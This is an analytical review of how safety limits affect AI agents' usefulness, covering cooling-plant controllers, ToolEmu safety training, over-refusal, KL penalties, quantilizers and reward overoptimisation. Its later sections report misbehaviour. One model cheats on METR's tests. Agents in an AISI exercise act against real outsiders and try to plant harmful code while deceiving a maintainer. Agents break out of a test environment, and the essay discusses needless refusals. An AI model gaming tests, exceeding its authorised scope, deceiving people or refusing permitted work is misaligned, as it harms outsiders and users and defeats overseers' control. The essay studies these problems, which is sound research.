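Chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning in large buildings, usually run on fixed rules for which machines to use and at what temperatures. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tried a learning agent instead at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls.

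Every five minutes the agent chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It first generates about 100,000 combinations that satisfy 59 rules about permitted settings. Ten neural networks then predict how much energy each combination would use and whether it would break any of 24 limits on conditions in the plant. The agent keeps a combination only if, for every such limit,

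μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ measures how much they disagree, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the agent is. If the limit on water temperature is 45°F and α is 1, a combination with an average prediction of 44°F passes when σ is 0.5 but fails when σ is 1.5. The agent therefore stays further from a limit when its predictions are less certain. It usually picks the remaining combination with the best energy prediction, again with a deduction for uncertainty, and about 5% of the time it tries a promising one that it knows less about.

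The agent and the old rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept within the 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. The building managers tolerated small violations.

So an agent with 83 limits can beat the system it replaces. The savings don't show how much the limits reduced its usefulness, however, because nobody ran it without them and the researchers had no time to test variations. Some limits clearly made the agent less useful and added little safety. They sometimes left it with no permitted action or ruled out settings that the old rules were using. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these limits. The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but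 they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance, and getting the list right took a lot of time.

The agent also learned to run right up to a limit. The limit was 45°F at the main supply sensor, but one chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The agent learned that it could set that chiller to 47°F and still keep the main sensor's reading at 45°F. This saved energy and broke no rule. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have pushed the real temperature past the limit.

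If the agent broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, the plant automatically returned to the old rules, and only a person could switch the agent back on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

### Cooling data centres

A longer trial took place in a commercial data centre in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only on records of the existing controllers' behaviour, so it never had to experiment on the real equipment. Their training method rewards low energy use and safe temperatures, but subtracts the squared distance between the agent's action and the recorded one, which is a practical way to keep the agent close to a base policy.

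The operator at first let the agent control only four of the air-cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The table shows how much the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' energy use fell compared with the old controllers.

| Units the agent controlled | Saving in room A | Saving in room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All | 21% | 20% |

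This comparison comes closer to measuring how much usefulness a limit removes. With the agent restricted to four units, savings were three to six percentage points lower, but most of the benefit remained. The tests took place in different months, so the season may explain part of the difference. Zhan and colleagues observed no breach of the temperature limits over more than 2,000 hours in total.

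They also compared their agent with other methods on a small test system with 22 servers. Two of the other methods used less energy but let the air in front of the servers get too warm. Keeping to a temperature limit therefore does take extra energy, but this comparison can't isolate how much because the methods also differ in other ways.

The percentages cover only the energy used by the air-cooling units, not the energy used to chill their water. The agent saved energy mainly by slowing the fans, but it also opened the cold-water valves slightly wider, which can increase the energy needed for chilling. Zhan and colleagues expect this increase to be marginal. The saving was also small, at roughly 5 kilowatts in a room whose servers drew over 550 kilowatts.

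Other results are weaker. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of 3.08% when an agent controls only the air units and 4.09% when it also sets the chilled water temperature. The agent stayed within the temperature and humidity limits throughout. But these figures come from a detailed simulation of a real data centre, and the simulation's estimates of total cooling power were off by 1.86% on average. The savings are not much larger than these errors, although the errors may affect the agent and the ordinary controller equally and cancel out.

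*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the best-known claim in this field, that neural networks cut Google's cooling energy by 40%, drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real use lags behind the development of new algorithms.

### A simple controller that can take over

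Aircraft designers often pair complex software with a simpler backup, an approach the computer scientist Lui Sha called the Simplex architecture. A sophisticated controller flies the aircraft, and the backup is a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly tested and analysed. The system switches to the backup before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

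A small drone that must not cross a fence shows how a safety limit reduces usefulness. A complex controller flies the drone, and a simple one takes over near the fence and only brakes, at 2.5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. At 10 metres per second, the drone travels 5 metres before braking starts and another 20 while stopping, so the complex controller must hand over control 25 metres from the fence. At 20 metres per second, it must hand over at 90 metres. The lost space matters very little in a large field and a great deal in a small yard, and stronger brakes would reduce it in both.

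The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because safety depends on the brakes, the sensors and the rule for switching. But the design needs a simple action that is always safe, such as stopping a drone. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may have no safe way to stop.

The timing of the takeover also matters. The F-16 fighter has a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted. The system's designers wanted it to wait until nearly the last moment, because pilots would switch it off if it kept interrupting normal low flying.

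### Why these limits cost so little

In the cooling and flight systems, people already knew which harms to prevent and had sensors that could detect them within minutes or less. Each system had a tested fallback and allowed the agent only a few actions. In the cooling system, the electricity meter measured usefulness reliably because an agent controlling pumps cannot tamper with it.

The old controllers had also left a lot of room for improvement within the limits. Fixed rules can't adjust to every combination of weather, demand and equipment, so an agent could save energy without approaching a dangerous temperature. A limit reduces usefulness only slightly when most of the good options are within it. Luo and colleagues found smaller savings in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines were already running near full capacity.

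Even 83 limits would not prevent Legionella, which can also grow in cooling towers, unless someone had thought to include it.

### Training an agent to be safe or helpful

Language-model agents meet few of these conditions. Their users make vague requests, and an agent may have hundreds of possible actions. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied the trade-off with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most are legitimate requests with a hidden risk. One user wants a patient to have "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the dose. Another asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible.

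A second language model simulates the tools, and a third scores each run from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Notices missing information and offers the user clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Uses its tools to find a safe approach, then acts | 3 | 3 |

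Plaut collected 3,888 runs by trying 27 versions of existing models on every task. He then trained four fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to the same task to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one, while discouraging large departures from the model's starting point. Plaut trained some copies for safety, some for helpfulness, some for one and then the other, and some for the average of both scores. He trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, using three random splits. Two models served as judges, and each copy's test was scored by the judge that had not scored its training data.

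He expected the original models to be safe and to become less safe when he trained them for helpfulness. In fact they were unsafe from the start, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out what they needed to know. He therefore trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help).

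S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If these scores were 2.5, 1.0 and 2.26, for example, persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or 84%, which was also the average in the experiment. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training.

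This is encouraging for safety, because later training may not undo an agent's caution, but less so for usefulness, because a model that has learned to hold back may be hard to make helpful again. Plaut also acknowledges that his helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective.

Across all training combinations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on both scores at once only produced another point near the same line.

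### Task, training or score

Some agents did well on both safety and helpfulness, so the tasks themselves did not force a choice between them. With one judge, GPT-5 scored 2.66 for helpfulness and 2.28 for safety, compared with 2.16 and 1.28 for Phi 4, the best of the four models before training. With the other judge, GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Phi 4 on helpfulness but much higher on safety. In the runs that Plaut used as training data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). The strong negative relation appeared only in the trained models, which suggests that much of the conflict came from the training.

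The way Plaut selected pairs for the combined training may be part of the reason. He kept a pair only if one run's average score was at least 2 points higher than the other's. Since the highest possible average is 3, the worse run could average at most 1. A complete refusal typically averages 1.5 and a reckless success 1.5 to 2, so neither would normally be the worse run. The training therefore mostly compared good runs with runs that were poor on both measures, and almost never taught a model that gathering information and acting safely is better than refusing or rushing ahead. The combined training also had far fewer pairs, about 2,100 with one judge and 3,600 with the other, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each single score.

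The four models may also have lacked the skill to be both safe and helpful. GPT-5 is much more capable, and an agent must notice what is missing to ask the right question. Plaut thinks the safe and helpful strategies are not very complex, but he tested only one training method on one set of tasks. Repeating the experiment with pairs that rank a careful success above a refusal would help distinguish these explanations.

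Part of the measured drop in helpfulness comes from the scoring. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed that a patient's new dose should be 1,500 milligrams and got 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and got 2, though a clinic would surely prefer the question. Plaut deliberately excluded safety from the definition of helpfulness to measure the two separately, but as a result an agent can lose points for caution that its users would want.

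### Adding constraints without retraining

In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents safer without changing the models. They focused on agents that become more harmful as they refine their work over several attempts. For example, a GPT-4 agent that kept rewriting tweets to get more engagement also made them more toxic.

Under LCO, the model first lists three to five safety constraints for the task, such as not deleting protected files. It then proposes several actions, combines the better ones and changes the worse ones. Another model picks the result that best balances safety and effectiveness. If every option breaks a constraint, the agent stops. Wan and colleagues compared LCO on the ToolEmu tasks with Self-Defense, a method designed to resist malicious prompts, and Goal Priority, which instructs the model to put safety before the task.

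| Method | GPT-4: unsafe behaviour | GPT-4: helpfulness | Qwen2.5-72B: unsafe behaviour | Qwen2.5-72B: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.2% | 7.57 | 21.5% | 6.69 |
| Self-Defense | 7.0% | 4.17 | 16.7% | 4.35 |
| Goal Priority | 16.2% | 7.58 | 17.4% | 7.47 |
| LCO | 7.0% | 7.28 | 4.2% | 7.06 |

With GPT-4, Self-Defense and LCO reduced unsafe behaviour to the same rate, but Self-Defense lowered helpfulness by 3.4 points and LCO by only 0.3. How much helpfulness an agent loses for a given level of safety therefore depends heavily on the method used. With Qwen, LCO made the agent both safer and more helpful, so making an agent safer does not always make it less useful.

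These figures have limitations. GPT-4o helps choose the agent's actions and GPT-4 judges whether they were unsafe, so LCO may partly be learning to satisfy similar judges. The helpfulness score also ignores the extra computing needed to generate and compare options. Wan and colleagues report two different rates of unsafe behaviour for GPT-3.5 with LCO, 7.0% in the main results and 2.1% in a comparison of LCO's parts. The difference is about seven of the 144 tasks, so small gaps between methods mean little. All the models are also much older than those people now use as agents.

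### Needless refusal

An agent that refuses harmless requests is less useful and no safer. An average helpfulness score can hide these refusals, because a few refusals may lower it as much as many slightly worse answers. The share of harmless requests that an agent refuses measures the problem directly. XSTest (2023) measures this share in chatbots, using 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

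Whether a filter is worth the usefulness it removes also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. It will refuse about 21 of every 1,000 requests, and about 20 of those will be harmless. The same filter would be much easier to justify if half the requests were harmful. A refusal rate from a test with a fixed mix of questions is therefore a poor guide to how many refusals in real use are needless.

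Agents add a further difficulty because refusing can itself be harmful. In one ToolEmu scenario, a user asks an agent to send firefighters to a burning building. Refusing would normally get the highest safety score, but Plaut notes that here it could be one of the least safe responses. Agents can also stop halfway through a job or ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests, and counting refused questions would not detect either problem.

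### Limiting access instead of behaviour

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that companies can avoid much of this loss of usefulness by limiting what an agent can reach. Its author found that approving every command from the coding agent Claude Code was annoying and not very effective, because it was often unclear what a command was for. He soon gave blanket permission for many of them. But Claude Code could reach only the files in one folder, so letting it edit them freely was fairly safe. Other coding agents run in a separate virtual machine for each task, and a person reviews only the finished work.

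A company can limit an agent's access more easily than an employee's. An employee does many kinds of work, but the company can use a fresh copy of the agent for each task, as Drexler recommends.

Human review takes time, but outside fast work such as Gwern Branwen's trading example, the delay can be small. If a factory takes 18 months to build, a week spent checking the plans adds just over 1%. According to the article, banks, hospitals and other cautious businesses are likely to keep human review because mistakes cost them so much. Data-centre surveys cited by Zhang and colleagues support this view, with nearly 20% of serious failures costing more than $1 million. Operators' trust in decisions made by AI also fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

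The article includes no measurements of its own. One reader objected that isolation works only while an agent can't break out, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out during a security evaluation. Stronger isolation may be possible, but it would probably reduce usefulness more than the article suggests.

### Whether developers accept the cost

Developers of the most capable models have not been consistent about how much usefulness they will give up for safety. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing AI, and removed a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company may be unwilling to keep a limit it considers reasonable if its competitors don't keep it too.

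In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers. Most customers lose little, but security staff outside that group lose more because they need many of the same skills as attackers to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a model sacrifices much more usefulness than refusing some requests, because customers get none of the new model's benefits. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up only the improvement over that model. It also kept working on the series, and by November Gray Swan had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

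These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes give up substantial usefulness for safety, at least for a while. They don't show how much usefulness it gave up, since that would require knowing what customers would have done with the missing capabilities. They also don't show what OpenAI would do if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

### Measured, inferred and unknown costs

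The best measurements are of narrow restrictions. Zhan and colleagues could compare an agent that controlled four cooling units with one that controlled all of them, and Wan and colleagues could run the same model on the same simulated tasks with different defences. The usefulness lost to the cooling limits themselves is inferred from the settings they ruled out and from rival methods that saved more energy by breaking them. The loss from human review and restricted releases is also mostly inferred, from how long reviewers take and what customers can no longer do.

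None of this evidence is a good measure of how much safety limits reduce an agent's usefulness in long, open-ended work, such as running a company, directing scientific research or defending a large computer network. A fair test would need the same agent to do many similar jobs, some with its limits and some without, and few organisations would let it work without them. People would also have to agree on how well each job had gone, which might take years to become clear.

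Rare disasters make the comparison even harder, because a system could complete 10,000 jobs without one and still have a one in 10,000 chance of disaster on each job. A company can learn within a month that a limit has slowed its work by 5%, but it may never learn whether the limit prevented a disaster.

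## Whether limits hold when optimisation gets stronger

A limit that works on today's agents may fail on agents that are better at finding high scores. Most of the direct evidence concerns the KL penalty, the deduction from an agent's score for moving away from its base policy, because developers of language models have used it widely. This evidence suggests that the penalty protects less as the errors an agent can exploit get larger, and that an agent can stay close to an imitation of people while behaving as no person would. A quantilizer's cap on each action avoids much of the first problem but still depends on a good base policy.

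### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring how far a proxy has drifted from what people want is expensive because researchers have to keep asking people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by replacing the people with a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the true reward. The model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable settings). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the labels to serve as proxies.

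A language model then optimised each proxy, either through reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and submitting the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward R followed

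R = d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n answers, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The KL divergence for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the results are roughly as follows.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
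| 150 | 4 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

An agent that chose from 24 million answers would do no better than one that took its first answer. The researchers chose a formula for the real curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data made the decline in true reward less severe. A larger agent gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller agent's, so size alone didn't make over-optimisation worse. This is mildly encouraging, though the researchers compared only two sizes of agent.

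The KL penalty kept the agent closer to its base policy, but at any given distance from that policy, the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. Stopping training early would have had much the same effect. This result may depend on the training settings.

They also calculated how the true reward might change if developers collected new human judgements during training and updated the proxy. Dividing the same total distance into k stages would add βd ln k to the final true reward, if α and β stayed the same and the distances added up. They did not test this, but it suggests that developers may be able to optimise a proxy further if people keep correcting it.

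*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

These results only partly answer the objection from Maier and colleagues that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for reward models of different sizes, but only because they had a gold model to define the true reward. Even then, they found no equally clear rule for the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out this gap and still describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. A developer with only human judgements would have to locate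 the peak by experiment, and repeat the experiment whenever the agent, proxy or task changed.

### Rare errors that are very large

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares the base policy to a set of starting beliefs about which answers are good, and the reward to evidence that updates them. Strong enough evidence can overcome any starting belief except a probability of zero. A large enough error in the reward can therefore make a bad action likely even if the base policy rarely takes it.

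Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much this depends on the size of rare errors. They treat the proxy score as the sum of the true value and an error X. The errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one falls more slowly than any exponential, or

e^(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every s > 0.

They prove that an agent can then reach any average proxy score, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, by occasionally exploiting enormous errors in the proxy.

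Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². The agent exploits errors above 100 in 10% of its answers, or errors above 1,000 in 1%, and so on. In each case its average proxy score rises by at least 10 points. The last column gives the KL divergence if errors were light-tailed instead, and the chance of an error larger than x were e^(−x).

| Smallest error exploited | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
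|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the divergence shrinks almost to zero as the errors get larger. If the errors are unrelated to the answers' true value, the answers are no better than the base policy's. "Catastrophic" here means only that the true gain vanishes. The exploited answers may also do harm, depending on what they are.

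A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would be much safer in this example. The base policy makes an error above 1,000 once in a million answers, so the quantilizer can make one at most once in 100,000, compared with once in 100 for the agent in the table. But stronger optimisation can still make a quantilizer less useful. Kwa and colleagues also studied a similar agent, which picks at random from everything scoring above a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, the average true value of its choices falls back to that of the base policy as the threshold rises.

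Their result for light-tailed errors is more hopeful. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit.

They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case is realistic. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences that the larger model would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from its base policy and gain only about 0.026 in reward, which is very little for such a large divergence.

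This is reassuring about those two models, but both are small and old. The hopeful result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and the researchers think they probably aren't in practice. Developers can avoid heavy tails by capping the reward. That removes the incentive to exploit rare, enormous errors, but not to exploit ordinary ones frequently. If a base policy cheats on 1% of its tests, a policy that always cheats can have a KL divergence from it of only ln 100, or about 4.6.

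### When the base policy is itself a guess

The base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent may behave unlike those people even if it stays close to the model.

Suppose a heating engineer would never switch off a certain safety alarm. Data from 1,000 of her working days wouldn't rule it out, so a model trained on them might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always switches off the alarm would then have a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the model, but an infinite divergence from the engineer. With a million days of data and a probability of 1 in a million, the divergence from the model would be about 13.8, so a thousand times as much data would only double the penalty.

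A limit on KL divergence constrains the agent less in new situations. Suppose something happens that is in none of the engineer's records. One theory is that she will go on working as usual, and another is that she will now do whatever earns the most reward. Both theories fit everything she has done so far. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, a careful imitator that favours simple theories still gives it about a millionth as much weight as the first. An agent could then maximise reward for the rest of its working life at a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

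More data helps by making simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Their proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so they also experimented with Mixtral, a real language model.

In their experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when another program judged the student's replies positive in tone. The agent's base policy was the unmodified Mixtral model, and its total KL divergence over the conversation could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others. The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides were silent, staying silent used very little of the KL allowance.

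A limit of 10 should let an agent make a type of conversation at most about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers' conversations would look like the agent's. When GPT-3.5 compared the agent's conversations with the unmodified model's, it chose the unmodified model's 85% of the time at the limit of 10 and 89% at the limit of 20. The result shows that an agent can find a loophole in an imitation of human behaviour, although the outcome was bad rather than dangerous, and silence is a much simpler strategy than those the researchers fear from advanced agents.

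The experiment also suggests that developers should limit the total divergence over a task, not the average per word. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without changing the total limit, the average per word fell, but silence was at least as common as in the shorter ones.

### Asking for help when the imitation is uncertain

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a base policy that assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory gives it. If two plausible theories give different probabilities for the engineer's next action, the policy uses the lower one.

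| Action | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Cautious base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the tank | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Call a colleague | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Switch off the alarm | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The remaining 10% is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the theories were equally likely, an ordinary imitation would average them and give a 5% probability to switching off the alarm, which an agent could then amplify. Under the cautious policy, no KL limit, however loose, would allow the agent to switch off the alarm.

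The guarantee holds with high probability if the plausible theories include the correct one. Nobody has found a practical way to build this base policy for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. The agent would also sometimes stop to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that it would ask less often over time, but in a new kind of work it might ask often enough to be much less useful. They expect such an agent to be "decently superhuman" rather than as capable as possible.

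### Measuring where the agent ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the usual penalty. One is to compare how often the agent and the base policy reach each situation, because small changes to each action can add up to a very different result. For example, an agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time may stay close to the base policy's doses while the patient's blood sugar leaves the healthy range.

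They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which penalises large departures more severely. If μ is the share of time the agent spends in each situation and action, and μ₀ is the base policy's share, then

χ² = E[μ/μ₀ − 1],

where E is the average over what the agent does. In the heavy-tailed example, exploiting errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers has a KL divergence of 0.08 but a χ² divergence of about 100. The χ² divergence stays at about 100 for errors above 10,000. For even heavier tails, such as 1/x^1.5, it would also shrink towards zero as the errors got larger, so changing the measure doesn't solve the problem completely.

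Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25. A designer can therefore tell when the guarantee stops protecting against a loss, provided that the estimates of r and χ² are correct.

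They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses, a chatbot and a small grid world. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher numbers are better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
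| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every agent without a penalty did much worse than its base policy. The χ² penalty did best on all five tasks, and the improvement for insulin was large. For the chatbot, the improvement over the KL penalty was small compared with the variation between runs. The two ways of counting situations are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single answer, so only the change to χ² could help in that case. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the choice between the two ways of counting to matter more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

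The figures use the best strength for each penalty. A designer would have trouble finding that strength without knowing the true reward, although the χ² penalty seemed to work over a wider range of strengths.

### How cheating changes a measure of ability

These experiments used weaker agents than those of 2026, some of which can look for ways round a test. METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software.

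METR counted an attempt as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the tests' reliable range |

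All three estimates come from the same set of attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them reliable. It usually counts cheating as failure, but an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. The wording of the task and other instructions may also affect how often an agent cheats.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours resembles the gap between true and proxy reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment. But it comes from one model, so we can't tell from it whether further training raised or reduced the model's honest performance.

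METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see. OpenAI had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, and such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried if a later model appeared to behave much better, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

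### Actions outside the authorised scope

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. Some of the agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs in which this happened and the number of separate actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
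|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, and given the agents open internet access. It had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. The rates therefore don't apply to the versions the public uses. The 19 actions are also not independent, since most came from one long sequence by a single agent. But about one in five Mythos 5 runs went outside the scope, which is too many to dismiss as a one-off.

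Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators suspected earlier disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI were publicity stunts. AISI is harder to suspect of this because it doesn't sell models and had to admit to failures in its own monitoring.

### Two explanations

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio blames this behaviour on the way developers train agents. They first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for getting correct answers, completing tasks with tools and getting high ratings from people or programs. After training, the agent behaves as if it were still seeking those rewards, though it no longer receives them.

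According to Bengio, agents that seek goals will also tend to develop instrumental goals such as survival and control. A larger model with more training searches more effectively for ways to succeed, so he expects misconduct to become more serious unless developers change how they train models. *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of his post, relates this to Goodhart's law. Nobody can describe acceptable behaviour precisely, and a more capable agent may find more ways to interpret the rules to its advantage. Bengio uses words like "seek" only to describe how the agents behave, and does not claim that they are conscious.

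The agents' behaviour may instead be due more to the circumstances of the test. AISI found that in a number of runs, faulty instructions had made the task appear impossible without going beyond its scope. An agent with such a task, open internet access and no rule against contacting outsiders might behave very differently from one with an ordinary job. The agents might also have thought that the people they contacted were part of the exercise. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

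Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went outside the scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. With filters off and internet access, Mythos 5 went outside the scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Unless faulty instructions affected Mythos 5 much more often, something about the models must matter too. Bengio's account doesn't explain this difference either, since the developers of both models use the kind of training he describes.

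The explanations are compatible, since training might make an agent persistent and a badly designed task might turn that persistence into misconduct. But if the task is the main cause, clear rules and solvable problems should nearly eliminate out-of-scope actions. If Bengio is right, such actions should continue and become harder to prevent as agents improve. Researchers could test this by giving several generations of agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same exercise, each with and without an explicit prohibition.

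### Instructions, training and explicit limits

GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that METR's tasks did not allow, so instructions alone are not a dependable limit. They may still help, since METR thinks their wording can change how often a model cheats. AISI's agents had no explicit instruction to avoid outsiders. AISI had thought this unnecessary because the developers had already trained the models to behave acceptably, but that training failed in at least ten runs.

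AISI now advises testers to build containment that works whether or not the model complies with it. AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from the rest of its systems, but no agent tried to break out, so this was not a severe test. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July.

None of these cases directly tests a quantilizer, because no agent chose at random from the best actions of a trusted base policy. The developers may have used a KL penalty during training, but neither METR nor AISI reports how strong it was or how the base policy would have behaved on the same tasks. A direct test would compare the base policy's rate of misconduct with the limited agent's. If a trusted policy went outside the scope in 0.1% of runs, a quantilizer that drew once per run with q = 0.1 should do so in at most 1%. If the agent's rate exceeded 1% by more than chance could explain, either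 it was not a true quantilizer or the estimate for the base policy was wrong.

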